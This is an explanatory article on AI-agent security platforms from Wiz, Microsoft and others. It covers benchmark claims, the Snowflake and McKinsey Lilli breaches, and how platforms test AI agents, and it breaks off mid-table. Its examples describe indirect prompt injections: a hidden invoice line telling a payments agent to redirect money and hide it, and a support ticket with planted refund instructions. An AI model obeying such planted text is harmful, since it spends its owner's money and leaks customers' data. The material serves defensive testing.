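# Red-team, blue-team and green-team platforms for testing the security of AI agents

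## What red, blue and green teams do, and what the platforms sell

Red-team, blue-team and green-team platforms are security products in which AI agents do work that human specialists have long done. Red agents look for weaknesses by acting as an attacker would. Blue agents sort alerts, investigate suspected attacks and write rules to detect them. Green agents trace a weakness to its cause and propose or apply a fix. The main examples are Microsoft Perception and the agents that Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, supplies to Google AI Threat Defense. Both came to market in 2026. Related products use much of the same vocabulary but test a customer's own AI agents, such as one that answers its clients or handles its invoices, by attacking them to see whether an outsider can take control.

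### AI agents and prompt injection

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools. The model only produces text, so to act, it writes a request in a fixed format that names a tool (such as search, email or a payment service) and fills in the details. The software around the model, known as the harness, carries out the request and returns the result to the model as text. The model then writes its next request, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. The harness also determines which tools the agent has and what each tool may access, so the damage an agent can do depends at least as much on its permissions as on its model.

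Suppose an agent's owner asks it to go through the morning's email and pay any bills that are due. One of the messages its email tool returns looks like a plumber's invoice but contains a line of white text on a white background. The line says that the bank details have changed, and tells the agent to send all of today's payments to a new account and leave this out of the summary. The owner never sees the line, but the model receives it in the same stream of text as the owner's request, and nothing in that stream reliably separates an instruction from data phrased as one. If the agent complies, it sends the money using the owner's permissions, so the attacker doesn't have to steal a password or break any software.

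Security researchers call text that makes an AI agent follow an attacker's instructions a prompt injection. The plumber's invoice is an indirect injection, because the text arrives in data the agent reads. In a direct injection, the attacker types the instructions into the conversation, as a customer might with an online shop's chatbot. Indirect injection is the harder problem for agents because the attacker doesn't need access to the agent, only a way to put text where the agent will look, such as a web page, a calendar invitation or a comment in a code file.

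### Where the colours come from

Computer security took the terms "red team" and "blue team" from military exercises. Cybersics' *What is the Cybersecurity Color Wheel Model?* traces them to wargames of the 1960s and 1970s, in which red attacked and blue defended. In a company, a red team stages mock attacks, including penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in), while a blue team runs the defences and responds to incidents. Purple, the mixture of red and blue, came to mean the two teams working together. eSecurity Planet's *The Next Generation of Red and Blue Security Testing is Purple Team* reported on the idea from the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas on 26 July 2017.

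The green team's history is less settled. April Wright, then a security specialist at Verizon, added it to the scheme in a talk on the same day at the same conference. In *Orange Is The New Purple*, Wright (2017) argued that red and blue teams were leaving out the people who write the software. She added them as a yellow team of "builders", alongside the red "breakers" and blue "guardians", and named the combinations by mixing the colours. Red and yellow make orange, which teaches developers to think like attackers, and blue and yellow make green.

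Wright's green team standardises logs, tunes detection and improves visibility into important functions, so that investigators have something to work with after an incident. One of its goals is for the organisation to keep a closer watch on code that it already knows to be insecure, but repair is not on its list of tasks. A sample checklist for software projects elsewhere in her slides includes patching and remediation after testing, but she does not assign that work to a team of any colour. She also told her audience that the orange and green teams need not be formal activities.

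The scheme spread as a colour wheel. Ordina's *The Color Wheel of Information Security* credits Wright with the third team and Louis Cremen with the graphic, which appeared in HackerNoon's *Introducing the InfoSec Colour Wheel*. Microsoft did not invent the colours it later adopted, as Foley (2026) points out in *Microsoft's Latest Security Play*, which describes them as common security terms, with green standing for "responsive". That description is right for red and blue, but green had no fixed meaning, although the word was already in use. Microsoft and Wiz use it in a sense quite different from Wright's.

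How well the agents can be compared with people depends partly on whether people already do the same job. Google Cloud matches Wiz's agents to the human teams they support. The Red Agent automates penetration testing and the Blue Agent drives threat investigations, both of which are recognised jobs with established practices. The human work behind a green agent is usually divided among developers, cloud engineers and IT administrators, most of whom would not call themselves a security team.

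### The agent as tester and the agent as target

In Perception and the Wiz product, AI agents test and defend a company's websites, cloud accounts, user identities, laptops and code. In the related group of products, an AI agent is the thing being tested, called the target agent. Its attacker may be another AI agent, a script that works through a list of hostile messages, or a person. "AI red teaming" can refer to either arrangement, so a reader of a vendor's brochure has to work out which one the vendor is selling.

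The two kinds of test differ in the evidence they produce and in how the weaknesses are fixed. A red agent that gets past a login page can usually do so again by the same steps, and it reports a finding, which is a weakness together with evidence that an attacker could exploit it. A target agent may refuse a malicious instruction nine times and follow it on the tenth, so a single attempt is weak evidence of how it will behave. A developer can correct faulty login code, but no comparable line of code makes a language model open to injection. The owner of a target agent mostly has to narrow its permissions or add guardrails, which are filters and rules that check what goes into the agent and what it tries to do.

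The products overlap when a company's AI agents are among the systems it has to defend. Wiz illustrated its launch with an example in which its Red Agent examines a company's internet-facing AI chatbot and finds an authentication bypass, a way to use the chatbot without proving one's identity. The Red Agent then uses ordinary-language prompts to extract personal and financial data from the systems behind the chatbot. The Green Agent traces the cause and identifies the developer responsible, while the Blue Agent investigates suspicious activity on the machine that hosts the chatbot.

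This example is only partly a test of the second kind, even though an AI agent attacks an AI application in it. The Red Agent got in through a conventional flaw, missing authentication, and the example would work much the same way if the application were a search form instead of a chatbot. Fixing the authentication would keep strangers out, but a legitimate customer, or a document the chatbot reads on a customer's behalf, might still be able to get the chatbot to disclose the same information. Products built to attack target agents are designed to test for that. Wiz's example is also an illustration written for a launch, and it names no customer.

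Microsoft approached the overlap through supervision, extending Perception in October 2026 to what it calls "agentic insiders", the AI agents that a company has installed and given access to its data. Microsoft presented the extension in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (Abdo, 2026). According to *Microsoft expands Project Perception to police AI agents* (Lagonsin, 2026), the system discovers the agents at work in the company, assigns them identities and permissions, and calculates the risk of what each one is attempting at a given moment. "Guardian Agents", together with green and blue agents, intervene as the risk rises. The description does not mention red agents. The system it describes is a form of monitoring, which shows how an agent behaves under the conditions it happens to meet, and those may not include a determined attacker. A preview feature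 called Dynamic Agent Risk extends the same approach to agents from other suppliers, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, according to *Microsoft Perception è ora generalmente disponibile* (Spcnet.it, 2026).

The testers and defenders are also AI agents. A blue agent reads emails and logs that attackers may have written, and a red agent reads pages from systems it has no reason to trust. Either could encounter an indirect injection, so a company that buys such a platform has more agents to protect.

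### The launches

The practice of dividing security work among specialised agents is older than the red-, blue- and green-team platforms. In December 2024, Fujitsu announced agents for attack, defence and testing. It did not name them by colour, and its testing role takes the place of the repair role in later platforms.

At the RSAC security conference in San Francisco on 23 March 2026, Google Cloud (2026) announced that it had completed its purchase of Wiz and presented Wiz's red, blue and green agents. Wiz still serves customers on rival clouds, including those of Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle (Techzine, *Google Cloud expands its AI security capabilities through Wiz integration*, 2026), so a company can use the agents without using Google's cloud. SecurityBrief New Zealand later reported that the Blue Agent was generally available, the Green Agent was in public preview (open to customers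 for trial before full release) and the Red Agent was just entering public preview.

Google AI Threat Defense followed in May. Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud launches AI Threat Defence against attacks*, described it as a package of Google's Gemini models, Wiz, the code-repairing agent CodeMender and the incident-response firm Mandiant, arranged in four stages: preparation, scanning and prioritisation, remediation, and monitoring. The package includes the Wiz agents, but its stages do not correspond exactly to the team colours. For example, Google Cloud's *Outpace adversaries in the AI era* describes the Red Agent simulating attackers during preparation, and Google Cloud says that Wiz also calls on the agent after a code scan to prove that a suspected flaw is exploitable.

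Microsoft announced its own version, Project Perception, on 27 July and opened the public preview on 3 August. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Launches Flurry of AI Security Initiatives to Combat AI-Enabled Threats* (2026) likened it to Google's platform. In September the security company CrowdStrike named a pair of models Red Tempest and Blue Solano, and OpenAI has Daybreak Red and Daybreak Blue. Both pairs use only red and blue, the two older colours. CrowdStrike's are models rather than agents. A model becomes an agent once a harness gives it tools and a task.

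On 17 November, at its Ignite conference, Microsoft dropped "Project" from the name and moved Perception out of preview. *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview* (Kovacs, 2026) lists four blue agents and one red agent, the Recon Agent, as generally available. Spcnet.it also lists a green agent, the Posture Prioritization Agent, which ranks exposures. The red agent that tests web applications was still in preview, as was the Risk Reduction Agent, the green agent that proposes changes and coordinates patching.

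That gap fits poorly with Microsoft's case for the product, which rests on the speed of attacks and the number of vulnerabilities. Microsoft (2026) compared a phishing campaign that took about fourteen days a year earlier with similar recent activity that took 85 minutes and grew from 10 targeted users to 3,000. According to Microsoft figures repeated by Spcnet.it, the number of newly published software vulnerabilities rose from about 40,000 in 2024 to more than 96,000 in 2026, and organisations in 2025 fixed only 26% of the flaws in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. These figures are a reasonable argument for some automation, but the 26% figure reflects a shortage of repair, which is the part of Perception that Microsoft has been slowest to release.

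Customers pay for Perception by use. At the July launch, Foley reported that Microsoft would charge in "Security Compute Units", which agents would consume at different rates depending on how much computing a task needed. Microsoft's current product page lists pay-as-you-go pricing and one- or three-year commitments. It describes Perception as "AI that acts" and Security Copilot, the company's older chat assistant for security staff, as "AI that assists".

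### Where blue ends and green begins

The vendors agree fairly closely on what red teams do. They differ on who does triage, which means deciding which alerts or findings are real and which need attention first. Much of the confusion arises because triage applies both to alerts, which are signs that somebody may be attacking now, and to findings, which are weaknesses that perhaps nobody has used yet. Every vendor here has the blue team sort or investigate possible attacks, but the team that sorts findings differs between vendors.

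In Microsoft's July announcement, *Rethinking security for the age of AI*, red agents identify paths to compromise, blue agents "determine what represents meaningful risk", and green agents take corrective action. Forrester's *Microsoft’s Project Perception Announcement And How To Implement It Right* describes the same roles, with blue prioritising and evaluating what red has found before green builds the controls. Wiz divides the work differently. Its Red Agent validates that a weakness is exploitable, and the finding then goes to the Green Agent. According to Wiz's *Introducing the Green Agent*, that agent evaluates each issue in context, validates attack paths and determines the root cause before choosing a remedy. Google Cloud's *AI Threat Defense* lists the Green Agent under a single heading for triage and repair, and the Blue Agent under monitoring.

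By November, Microsoft's arrangement had become more like Wiz's. Its blue agents now triage alerts, investigate attacks and turn threat intelligence into detections, while its green agents "identify the exposures that matter most" and coordinate remediation.

| Scheme | Red | Blue | Green | Who judges which weaknesses matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human teams, July 2017 (Wright) | Breaks into systems | Guards systems | Guardians and builders improve logging and detection | No particular colour |
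| Wiz agents, March 2026 (Wiz) | Finds weaknesses in web applications and proves them exploitable | Investigates threats and gives a verdict on severity | Finds the root cause, the right owner and the fix | Green, after Red's proof |
| Google AI Threat Defense, May 2026 (Google Cloud) | Simulates attackers and proves exploitability | Detects and responds to threats | Triages and repairs live applications and cloud systems; CodeMender writes code fixes | Green, with Wiz setting priorities for investigation |
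| Project Perception, July 2026 (Microsoft) | Identifies paths to compromise | Investigates and decides what is a meaningful risk | Takes corrective action | Blue |
| Microsoft Perception, November 2026 (Microsoft) | Finds and validates paths to compromise | Triages alerts, investigates attacks, writes detections | Ranks exposures and coordinates remediation | Green |

Even Microsoft's current product page gives two definitions of green agents. In the overview they "remediate and harden", but in the FAQ they prioritise risks and recommend actions. The second is a much more modest role, because someone else has to carry out the actions.

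Where the line between the colours falls affects how separate discovery is from repair. In the July arrangement, an agent of another colour stood between the two and could in principle dismiss a finding before anyone changed a setting in response. That separation weakens when green both ranks the exposures and deals with them, although Microsoft preserves some of it by giving the two tasks to different green agents. A vendor that claims to do "triage" also needs to specify what it is triaging. A high score at sorting alerts is evidence of how well blue agents read signs of attack, but not of whether the same platform can pick the one dangerous finding out of a red agent's list of two hundred.

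## How red agents look for weaknesses in a company's systems

A red agent starts by finding targets. Companies often don't know everything they have put on the internet, because a developer may publish a test version of a service and forget it, or build an app with an AI coding tool without telling the security team. The Wiz Red Agent looks for these services and apps before it attacks anything. Its main targets are application programming interfaces (APIs), through which one program requests data or actions from another. For example, an airline's phone app fetches a booking through the airline's API. Each address that accepts such requests is an endpoint, and each endpoint should check who is making the request and what that person is allowed to see.

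### From a list of targets to a proven weakness

According to Wiz (2026), the Red Agent compiles its list of endpoints from the customer's cloud accounts, API documentation and a Wiz sensor on running machines. It also uses a crawler to read the code a website sends to every visitor's browser, which often names endpoints that no page links to. An outsider would have only what the crawler finds and any public documentation. The Red Agent attacks from outside but has more information than most outsiders about which endpoints to target, so its results are closer to what a well-informed attacker could do.

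For each target, the agent reads the API's specification to work out what each endpoint should accept and return, then hypothesises how the real behaviour might differ. For example, an endpoint that returns a customer's own booking might return a stranger's if the booking number in the request changes. The agent sends a request to test the hypothesis and uses the response to decide what to try next. Refusals help because an error message often reveals which check failed. Wiz's *Introducing the Red Agent POV Series* describes the agent as accumulating constraints from blocked attempts, so that each refusal leaves fewer possibilities to try.

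In one of Wiz's launch examples, the agent tested a community website that was supposed to admit only logged-in members. The agent read the code behind the public login page and found internal endpoints. When it requested data from them without credentials, the server rejected the request with an error message showing that it needed an identifier for the organisation that ran the community. That identifier was in the login page, and the site's code showed where to put it in a request. The server accepted it as proof of membership and returned the full member list. The agent then confirmed that posts, comments and attachments were exposed in the same way, and checked whether the flaw also affected other organisations' communities. Wiz says the scan took five minutes.

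Wiz calls this kind of exploitation safe, apparently meaning that the agent avoids disrupting the system. The agent can still retrieve personal data. In the community example, it proved the flaw by retrieving members' records, and in the chatbot example from the same launch, it extracted real names and addresses. Such proof is more convincing than a warning that a flaw might exist, but it puts personal data into the test's records, and a customer has reason to ask how long the vendor keeps those records.

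Findings rated high or critical become issues in the customer's Wiz account, with steps to reproduce them. Wiz adds details about the surrounding cloud, such as which machine runs the application, what permissions that machine has and which databases it can reach. The same authentication flaw is much more serious on a server with access to customer records than on an isolated test machine.

When the Red Agent became generally available, Wiz divided it into three modules:

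- The Web API Crawler does the discovery. It finds endpoints, including forgotten ones, and works out their structure and parameters.
- The API DAST Attacker forms hypotheses, probes and proves. DAST stands for dynamic application security testing, which means testing a running application by sending it requests.
- Secrets Blast Radius starts from a password or access key that somebody has already exposed on a public website, API or code repository. It tries the key with the service that issued it, to learn whether it still works and what it opens.

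The third module addresses a common problem in security work, which is deciding which of the many old keys in code repositories to replace first. A list of all of them is of little use for this, because a working key to a production database is far more urgent than a revoked one.

### Signature scanners and yearly tests

A conventional scanner checks systems against a catalogue of known flaws, such as software versions with published vulnerabilities or responses that match suspicious patterns. This is cheap and repeatable, but the catalogue has no entry for a mistake in a company's own code. Wiz gives the example of a business directory that charged credits for contact details. Wiz's Red Agent found an unused setting that the server still accepted, and switching it on showed free users the full phone numbers and email addresses. No component was out of date and the request was well formed,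 so a scanner could have recognised the flaw only if it had been configured to treat contact details as a paid feature.

A human penetration tester could have worked that out. Wiz objects to the cost and timing of human tests, which take weeks, cover a limited scope and describe the system as it stood on the day. The objection about timing is hard to fault, because if developers release new code the morning after a test, nobody tests it until the next engagement, which may be a year away. The Red Agent runs continuously on an inventory that Wiz keeps up to date.

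Wiz also claims that the agent finds flaws that people miss, but its evidence for this is weaker. It reports hundreds of critical risks in systems that vendors, penetration testers and bug bounty programmes (which pay outsiders for reporting flaws) had already examined for years. Wiz quotes Emil Vaagland, head of product security at Vend, as saying that the agent caught critical authorisation flaws after traditional testing and the company's bug bounty had fallen short. But almost any new tester finds something that earlier ones overlooked. A fair comparison would have human testers and the agent test the same systems, and count what each found that the other didn't. Wiz's launch and general-availability posts don't include one.

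### What Wiz's figures count

Wiz reports that in one month the agent completed hundreds of thousands of scans across about 1,000 environments and produced over 17,000 unique findings, more than 5,500 of them high or critical. That averages about 17 findings per environment, five or six of them serious, although a few very exposed companies may account for most of the findings.

Broken access control accounted for 54% of the unique findings. The category covers endpoints that require no login, requests that return another user's records, and unchanged default passwords. Some of these are the custom logic flaws that Wiz emphasises, but default passwords are not, and conventional tools check for them too. The same is true of servers that accept login tokens marked as unsigned, a well-known mistake that made up 63.9% of the agent's findings about bypassed login tokens. Wiz describes the 5,500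 serious vulnerabilities as validated, multi-step attack chains, but some missing logins may not take several steps to exploit.

Wiz counted over 10,000 validated critical risks reachable from the internet without logging in during the preview period, according to its general-availability announcement. Of the organisations that turned the agent on, 70% found a high or critical vulnerability they had not known about, and 35% had their first verified critical one within an hour of starting scans. Wiz does not state how many organisations turned it on. On its busiest day, the agent scanned 350,000 assets and processed 480 billion tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), or roughly 1.4 million tokens per asset.

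These figures don't show how often the agent is wrong. Two measures would, and the first is the share of reported findings that are real. Wiz requires proof, which should keep this share high, but an agent can prove that an endpoint returns data without proving that the data should be private. If a university publishes its staff directory on purpose, an agent that retrieves it hasn't found a weakness. Wiz gives no independent count of such false positives, and the agent that reports a weakness also validates it.

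The second measure is the share of existing weaknesses that the agent finds. Nobody knows the total for a live system, so 17,000 findings could be nearly all of them or a small fraction. Testers usually estimate the share by planting known flaws in a copy of a system and counting how many the tool finds. Wiz has not published a missed-weakness rate alongside its monthly figures. One of its own examples suggests why customers should want one. A cloud application accepted only links to GitHub, the code-hosting site. The Red Agent needed 96 iterations over three scan runs to get around the restriction and read the server's own files, including its credentials. A customer who saw only the first run's results might reasonably have concluded that the restriction worked.

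### The flaw in Snowflake's repository

In August 2026, Wiz (2026) published a detailed account of one discovery at the data-storage company Snowflake. Outsiders can check more of this case than of the monthly totals, because the faulty code was in a public GitHub repository and Snowflake confirmed the report. The agent tested an ordinary automation script as part of Wiz's work under Snowflake's vulnerability disclosure programme.

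The script ran whenever anyone opened an issue, GitHub's term for a bug report or request, and passed the title on to Jira, Snowflake's internal tracking system. An earlier version had handled the title as plain data, but a revised version inserted it directly into a command, so the machine would execute instructions that a stranger had written into a title. Security specialists call this script injection. A condition in the script appeared to limit who could trigger it, but it let everyone through because it checked a property that issues don't have.

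Snowflake merged the revised script on 18 June 2026. On 23 June Wiz found the flaw, exploited it and reported it, and Snowflake repaired the script the same day. The exploit had captured a Jira credential with read access to projects for engineering, security compliance and bug bounties. Snowflake replaced the credential on 24 June. Wiz says Snowflake's audit logs, which are not public, showed no visitors other than Wiz in the five days between the merge and the repair.

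Five days is fast, but GitHub had published guidance against exactly this pattern in July 2025, as The Next Web's *GitHub disputes Wiz’s claim that Copilot Autofix wrote a Snowflake flaw* points out, so a fixed rule could in principle have caught the flaw. GitHub's own security scan examined the file and didn't flag it. The Red Agent's more distinctive contribution was trying to exploit the flaw, whereas a scanner that matches patterns would have stopped at the warning. The agent's first exploit failed with a syntax error, and Wiz says that it analysed the error, corrected the command and succeeded.

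The agent may not have done all of this alone. Wiz claims in its summary that the agent discovered, exploited and assessed the flaw "without human intervention", but its researchers later write that "we crafted an issue title" and call the failed exploit "our first attempt". They may be speaking for their tool, but they attribute the same step to both the agent and themselves, and they publish no log of the agent's session that would show who did it.

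The unsafe lines came from a change dated 25 August 2025 that GitHub attributes to a Snowflake engineer, but most of the publicity concerned another claim, that GitHub's AI assistant Copilot had written them. Wiz had looked at the merged change, which combined all the separate changes in the proposal. It listed Copilot Autofix, a tool that suggests repairs, as a co-author, and Wiz took this to mean that Copilot had written the unsafe lines. According to The Next Web, The Hacker News then read the separate changes and found that Copilot had contributed to a different file.

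After a review, GitHub said that a human had written the code and that Copilot Autofix had neither contributed to it nor reviewed it. Wiz amended its post the same evening to say that Copilot had checked the change and missed the flaw, and that it was unclear whether AI had helped write the code. In a statement to ITPro (*Wiz CTO speaks out amid confusion over Snowflake-GitHub Copilot flaw*), Wiz's chief technology officer, Ami Luttwak, accepted that Copilot had not created the vulnerable lines but maintained that it had scanned them.

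Wiz and GitHub still disagree about whether a GitHub AI reviewed the code. They may partly be talking about different tools, since Luttwak refers to a scan by GitHub Advanced Security and GitHub's denial concerns Copilot Autofix. Each also had a commercial interest in the answer, because Google owns Wiz and Microsoft owns GitHub. Wiz did find a real flaw, which Snowflake then fixed, but the dispute gives readers a reason to be careful with the parts of Wiz's account that only Wiz can verify, including its claim that no human helped.

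### An ordinary flaw in McKinsey's AI platform

A red agent can compromise an AI system without trying to manipulate the model. On 28 February 2026, an agent built by the security start-up CodeWall attacked Lilli, the internal AI platform that employees of the consulting firm McKinsey use to chat, analyse documents and search the firm's research. The agent got in through Lilli's database.

CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* describes a sequence much like the Wiz loop. The agent found API documentation that McKinsey had left public, covering more than 200 endpoints, 22 of which required no login. One of these stored users' search queries in a database. The developers had protected the values that users typed but not the names of the fields that held them, so an attacker could put database commands in a field name. This is SQL injection, one of the oldest types of web flaw, but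 few tools look for it in field names. CodeWall says that OWASP ZAP, a widely used open-source scanner, did not detect it. The agent learned a little more about the query's structure from each error message, and after fifteen attempts the database began to return live data. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that the breach took two hours and $20 in tokens.

CodeWall lists 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts as accessible. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026), a commentary on the case, finds the flaw credible but the scale unproven. CodeWall published no technical proof, and its post does not distinguish the records the agent could have reached from those it retrieved. McKinsey acknowledged the flaws to The Register and said it had patched them within hours. It also said its forensic review had found no evidence that the researcher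 or anyone else had accessed client data or confidential information. The two accounts are compatible if CodeWall's totals mostly count data the agent could have reached but did not retrieve.

The database also held Lilli's system prompts, the standing instructions for how the model should behave and what it should refuse. CodeWall says that the same flaw let the agent write to the database, so an attacker could have changed the instructions for every user at once, removing restrictions or slanting the advice that consultants received. CodeWall does not report having changed any prompts. Its claim that such a change "leaves no log trail" is too strong, as the commentary notes, because a company may well log changes to its database. Still, anyone assessing an AI agent has to check where its instructions are stored, because Lilli could have done very well on a test that only sent it hostile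 messages, even if outsiders could edit its prompts.

CodeWall says that its agent suggested McKinsey as a target, citing the firm's public disclosure policy, but it is not clear that the policy covered Lilli.

### Microsoft's Recon Agent and the map it works from

The Recon Agent is the only red agent Microsoft has fully released. Its name comes from reconnaissance, the stage in which an attacker maps a target before trying to break in. In its July launch post, Microsoft described its red agents only as a group.

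According to the post, Microsoft combines data from its security products on devices, user identities, alerts and known exposures, and organises it into graphs that red, blue and green agents can all consult. One graph shows what each account can access, and another shows how an intruder could move between machines. For example, an intruder might exploit an unpatched flaw in a laptop, take over the account of the administrator who uses it, and then reach a server that stores the key to a payroll database.

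Each of those steps could look tolerable by itself, so it makes sense to look at the whole path. But a path on a graph is only a prediction until somebody follows it. For example, the administrator's account might require a second login factor that the graph doesn't record. Microsoft says on its product page that its red agents simulate attacks, but it doesn't explain in the launch post how an agent tests the steps of a path or what it accepts as proof. Wiz has been more specific on both points.

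### Microsoft's 96% on CyberGym

The figure that Microsoft promoted most heavily at the July launch was a 96% score on the CyberGym benchmark. That score belongs to MDASH, a separate Microsoft harness, and not to the Recon Agent or any other red agent in Perception. MDASH uses more than 100 agents to search source code for vulnerabilities, validate them and help repair them, and its results feed into Perception. Forrester also distinguishes MDASH, which scans for vulnerabilities, from Perception, which is meant to cover everything from attack paths to repair.

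*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, collects 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects. All are memory-safety flaws, in which a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't, and nearly all the code is in C or C++. In the standard task, the agent receives the unrepaired code and a description of the flaw, which usually includes its type, cause and approximate location. The agent has to produce an input that triggers the flaw.

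An agent completes a benchmark task if its input crashes the program as it was before the repair but doesn't crash the repaired version. Requiring the repaired version not to crash ties the crash to the flaw in the description, because an input that exploited some other flaw would usually crash both versions. The agent's score is the share of the 1,507 tasks it completes.

Microsoft did not apply the second condition when calculating its 96% score. In a clarification dated 13 August in *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH*, Suleyman and Gallot (2026) explain that the score counts any crash, whichever flaw caused it. The score is 90.4% if at least one of the agent's candidate inputs must trigger the intended flaw, and 86.3% if the agent must choose a single input to submit. CyberGym's public leaderboard lists the 86.3% score. The highest and lowest of these scores differ by about 145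 tasks.

Microsoft's launch chart compared the 96% with rival scores of 83.2% to 85.6%. Based on this, The Decoder's *Microsoft launches its own cybersecurity model MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* reported a 12-point lead over Mythos, Anthropic's restricted cybersecurity-capable model. For Mythos, at least, the comparison mixed two different measures, both of which Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.

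| System | Any crash | Intended flaw | How the intended-flaw score was counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDASH with MAI-Cyber-1-Flash and GPT-5.4 | 96.0% | 90.4% | At least one of several inputs succeeds |
| The same | 96.0% | 86.3% | The agent chooses one input |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.4% | 83.8% | One attempt per task |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 97.1% | 83.1% | One attempt per task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.7% | 78.1% | One attempt per task |

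On Microsoft's chosen measure, both Mythos models score higher than MDASH, and Opus 4.8 is almost level with it. On the intended flaw, MDASH leads Mythos 5 by 2.5 or 6.6 points, depending on which of Microsoft's two scores is more comparable to Anthropic's single attempt. Part of that lead may come from the harness, since Anthropic tested a model and Microsoft tested a system of many agents and several models. Microsoft's clarification doesn't include any-crash scores for the Gemini and GPT models on its chart. Google's CyberGym result came from another setup, in which its code-repair agent could call the model up to five times before producing one report, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview*.

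An unintended crash can still be useful to a defender. Wang and colleagues report on the benchmark's website that such crashes led them to ten previously unknown vulnerabilities, which had been in the software for an average of 969 days. The any-crash score is therefore reasonable to publish, as long as every entry on the chart is measured the same way.

The larger limitation is that CyberGym's standard task tells the agent what is wrong and roughly where, which a red agent in a company's systems wouldn't know. depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* makes this objection and adds that the task is now saturated, so small differences near the top reflect quirks of the benchmark as much as skill. depthfirst sells security tools and has an interest in how buyers compare them, but the objection about the description follows directly from the task's design. depthfirst recommends newer tests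 such as CyberGym-E2E, from the same Berkeley group, in which agents have to discover a flaw, prove it and write the repair.

An internal Anthropic test suggests how much a description of the flaw helps an agent. Mythos 5 was given about 830 entry points to open-source programs, with no clues about where the flaws were. It caused a memory-safety crash or something more serious on 80.0% of them. On 32.4% it gained some ability to write to the program's memory, and on 13 entry points it took control of what the program did next. The tasks differ from CyberGym's, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but the results show that causing a crash is often not enough for a usable attack.

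Microsoft added a small model, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, to MDASH. It handles up to 90% of the tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 handles the hardest. Microsoft's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash Model Card* (2026) reports that the new model raised MDASH's CyberGym score from 88.4% to 95.95%, but doesn't specify whether the earlier figure also counted any crash. Microsoft says the new configuration costs half as much as its previous best, which matters for a system meant to scan code constantly.

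The model card also gives results for the model with only a simple harness. It scored zero in all three categories of ExploitGym, a test of writing working exploits. On CVEBench, where agents exploit real vulnerabilities in web applications, it scored 0.314. Of the benchmarks on the card, CVEBench most resembles the work of a red agent that tests websites. Microsoft notes that the model may do better inside MDASH and plans to use the model for more of Perception's work.

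## How a platform attacks an AI agent under test

Platforms that test an AI agent attack it mostly through its model. They put hostile text where the agent will read it and record whether the agent then misuses its tools. CodeWall's agent, by contrast, got into McKinsey's AI platform through the database, so it didn't have to manipulate the model.

Suppose an online garden furniture shop has an AI agent for customer service. The agent can read support tickets, look up orders, issue refunds and write replies, and each morning an employee asks it to deal with the new tickets. Its instructions allow a refund only if the customer has returned the goods or sent a photograph of the damage. The refund tool checks only that the order exists and that the refund is no larger than the price, so it doesn't enforce that rule.

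A customer who bought a $640 table wants a refund while keeping the table. The customer opens a ticket complaining that a $30 plant pot arrived late, and hides instructions in the ticket telling the agent to refund the table. Staff who open the ticket see only the complaint, but the agent also receives the instructions. This is an indirect prompt injection, and the shop wants to know whether it works before a customer tries it.

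### The steps of a test campaign

The platform must first connect to the target agent. The simplest connection is the one a customer uses, such as a chat window or an API that accepts a message and returns a reply. That wouldn't be enough to test the shop's agent, because the hostile text has to arrive in a ticket and the damage happens in the refund system. The tester also needs a way to create tickets and a record of the agent's tool calls, which the harness can supply. Ideally, the test runs on a copy of the shop's systems, with made-up customers and a payment service that moves no money.

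The platform next profiles the agent's tools, data and permissions. Prisma AIRS, a platform from the security company Palo Alto Networks, starts this as soon as a customer adds an agent. According to the company's *How AI Red Teaming Evolves with the Agentic Attack Surface* (2026), it "interrogates" the agent's business context and tests what the agent can do and which tools it can reach. If the platform does this by asking the agent, the answers need checking, because a language model may omit a tool or describe one it doesn't have. The harness's configuration is a better source if the customer will share it.

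The profile should identify which of the agent's inputs outsiders can write and which of its tools can do harm. At the shop, anyone can write a ticket and the refund tool pays out money, so a stranger might be able to use a ticket to make the agent pay them. If the agent could only draft replies for staff to send, it might be just as easy to manipulate, but the shop would have much less to lose.

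The platform then chooses goals an attacker would have, such as getting a refund for goods the customer kept or learning where another customer lives. Dreadnode's *AI Red Teaming*, the documentation for a competing platform, lists more than 260 ready-made goals, and testers can add their own. Prisma AIRS writes goals to suit the agent, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Enhanced AI Red Teaming for AI Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*. Ready-made goals make it easier to compare two agents, or the same agent before and after a change. But they won't cover details like the shop's rule about photographs, and the losses that matter most to a business often depend on such details.

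A goal also has to be specific enough to check. If the goal is to get the agent to refund an order that the visible complaint doesn't mention, the platform can compare the order number in the refund with the one in the complaint. With a vaguer goal, such as "make the agent misbehave", two people reading the same log could disagree about whether the attack succeeded.

For each goal, the platform generates attempts, which in the shop's case are different versions of the ticket. In some, the planted text is disguised as a note from the finance department, and in others as an automatic notice of a change in refund policy. Some versions conceal the text in the formatting, while others leave it visible in the middle of a long forwarded email that people are unlikely to read in full.

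The platform runs each version several times, since the agent may ignore an instruction once and follow it later. Between runs, the platform must restore the orders and clear anything the agent has stored. Otherwise, an agent that refunds the table on the third run may see on the fourth that the customer already has the money and leave the order alone, which would make the agent look safer than it is.

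Some attacks take one turn, in which the agent reads the ticket and acts. In an attack that takes several turns, the customer might reply to the agent's first message, give a plausible reason for a refund and mention the table only after the agent has agreed in principle. Palo Alto Networks argues that tests designed for chatbots miss such failures because they cover a single conversation, while an agent can fail over many steps and across separate sessions.

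The platform records the agent's messages and tool calls during the attempts, then produces a report. Dreadnode's reports group findings by severity, give an attack success rate (the share of attempts that reached their goal) and match the findings to published lists of risks. A person can reclassify a finding or change its severity, and the platform then recalculates its totals. This is a sensible way to correct mistakes, but the success rate may then partly reflect the reviewer's decisions, so reviewers need to record their reasons for each change with the result. After the owner makes repairs, the platform runs the attempts again.

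### What the log shows

If the attack on the shop's agent works, the log might look like this:

| Step | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|
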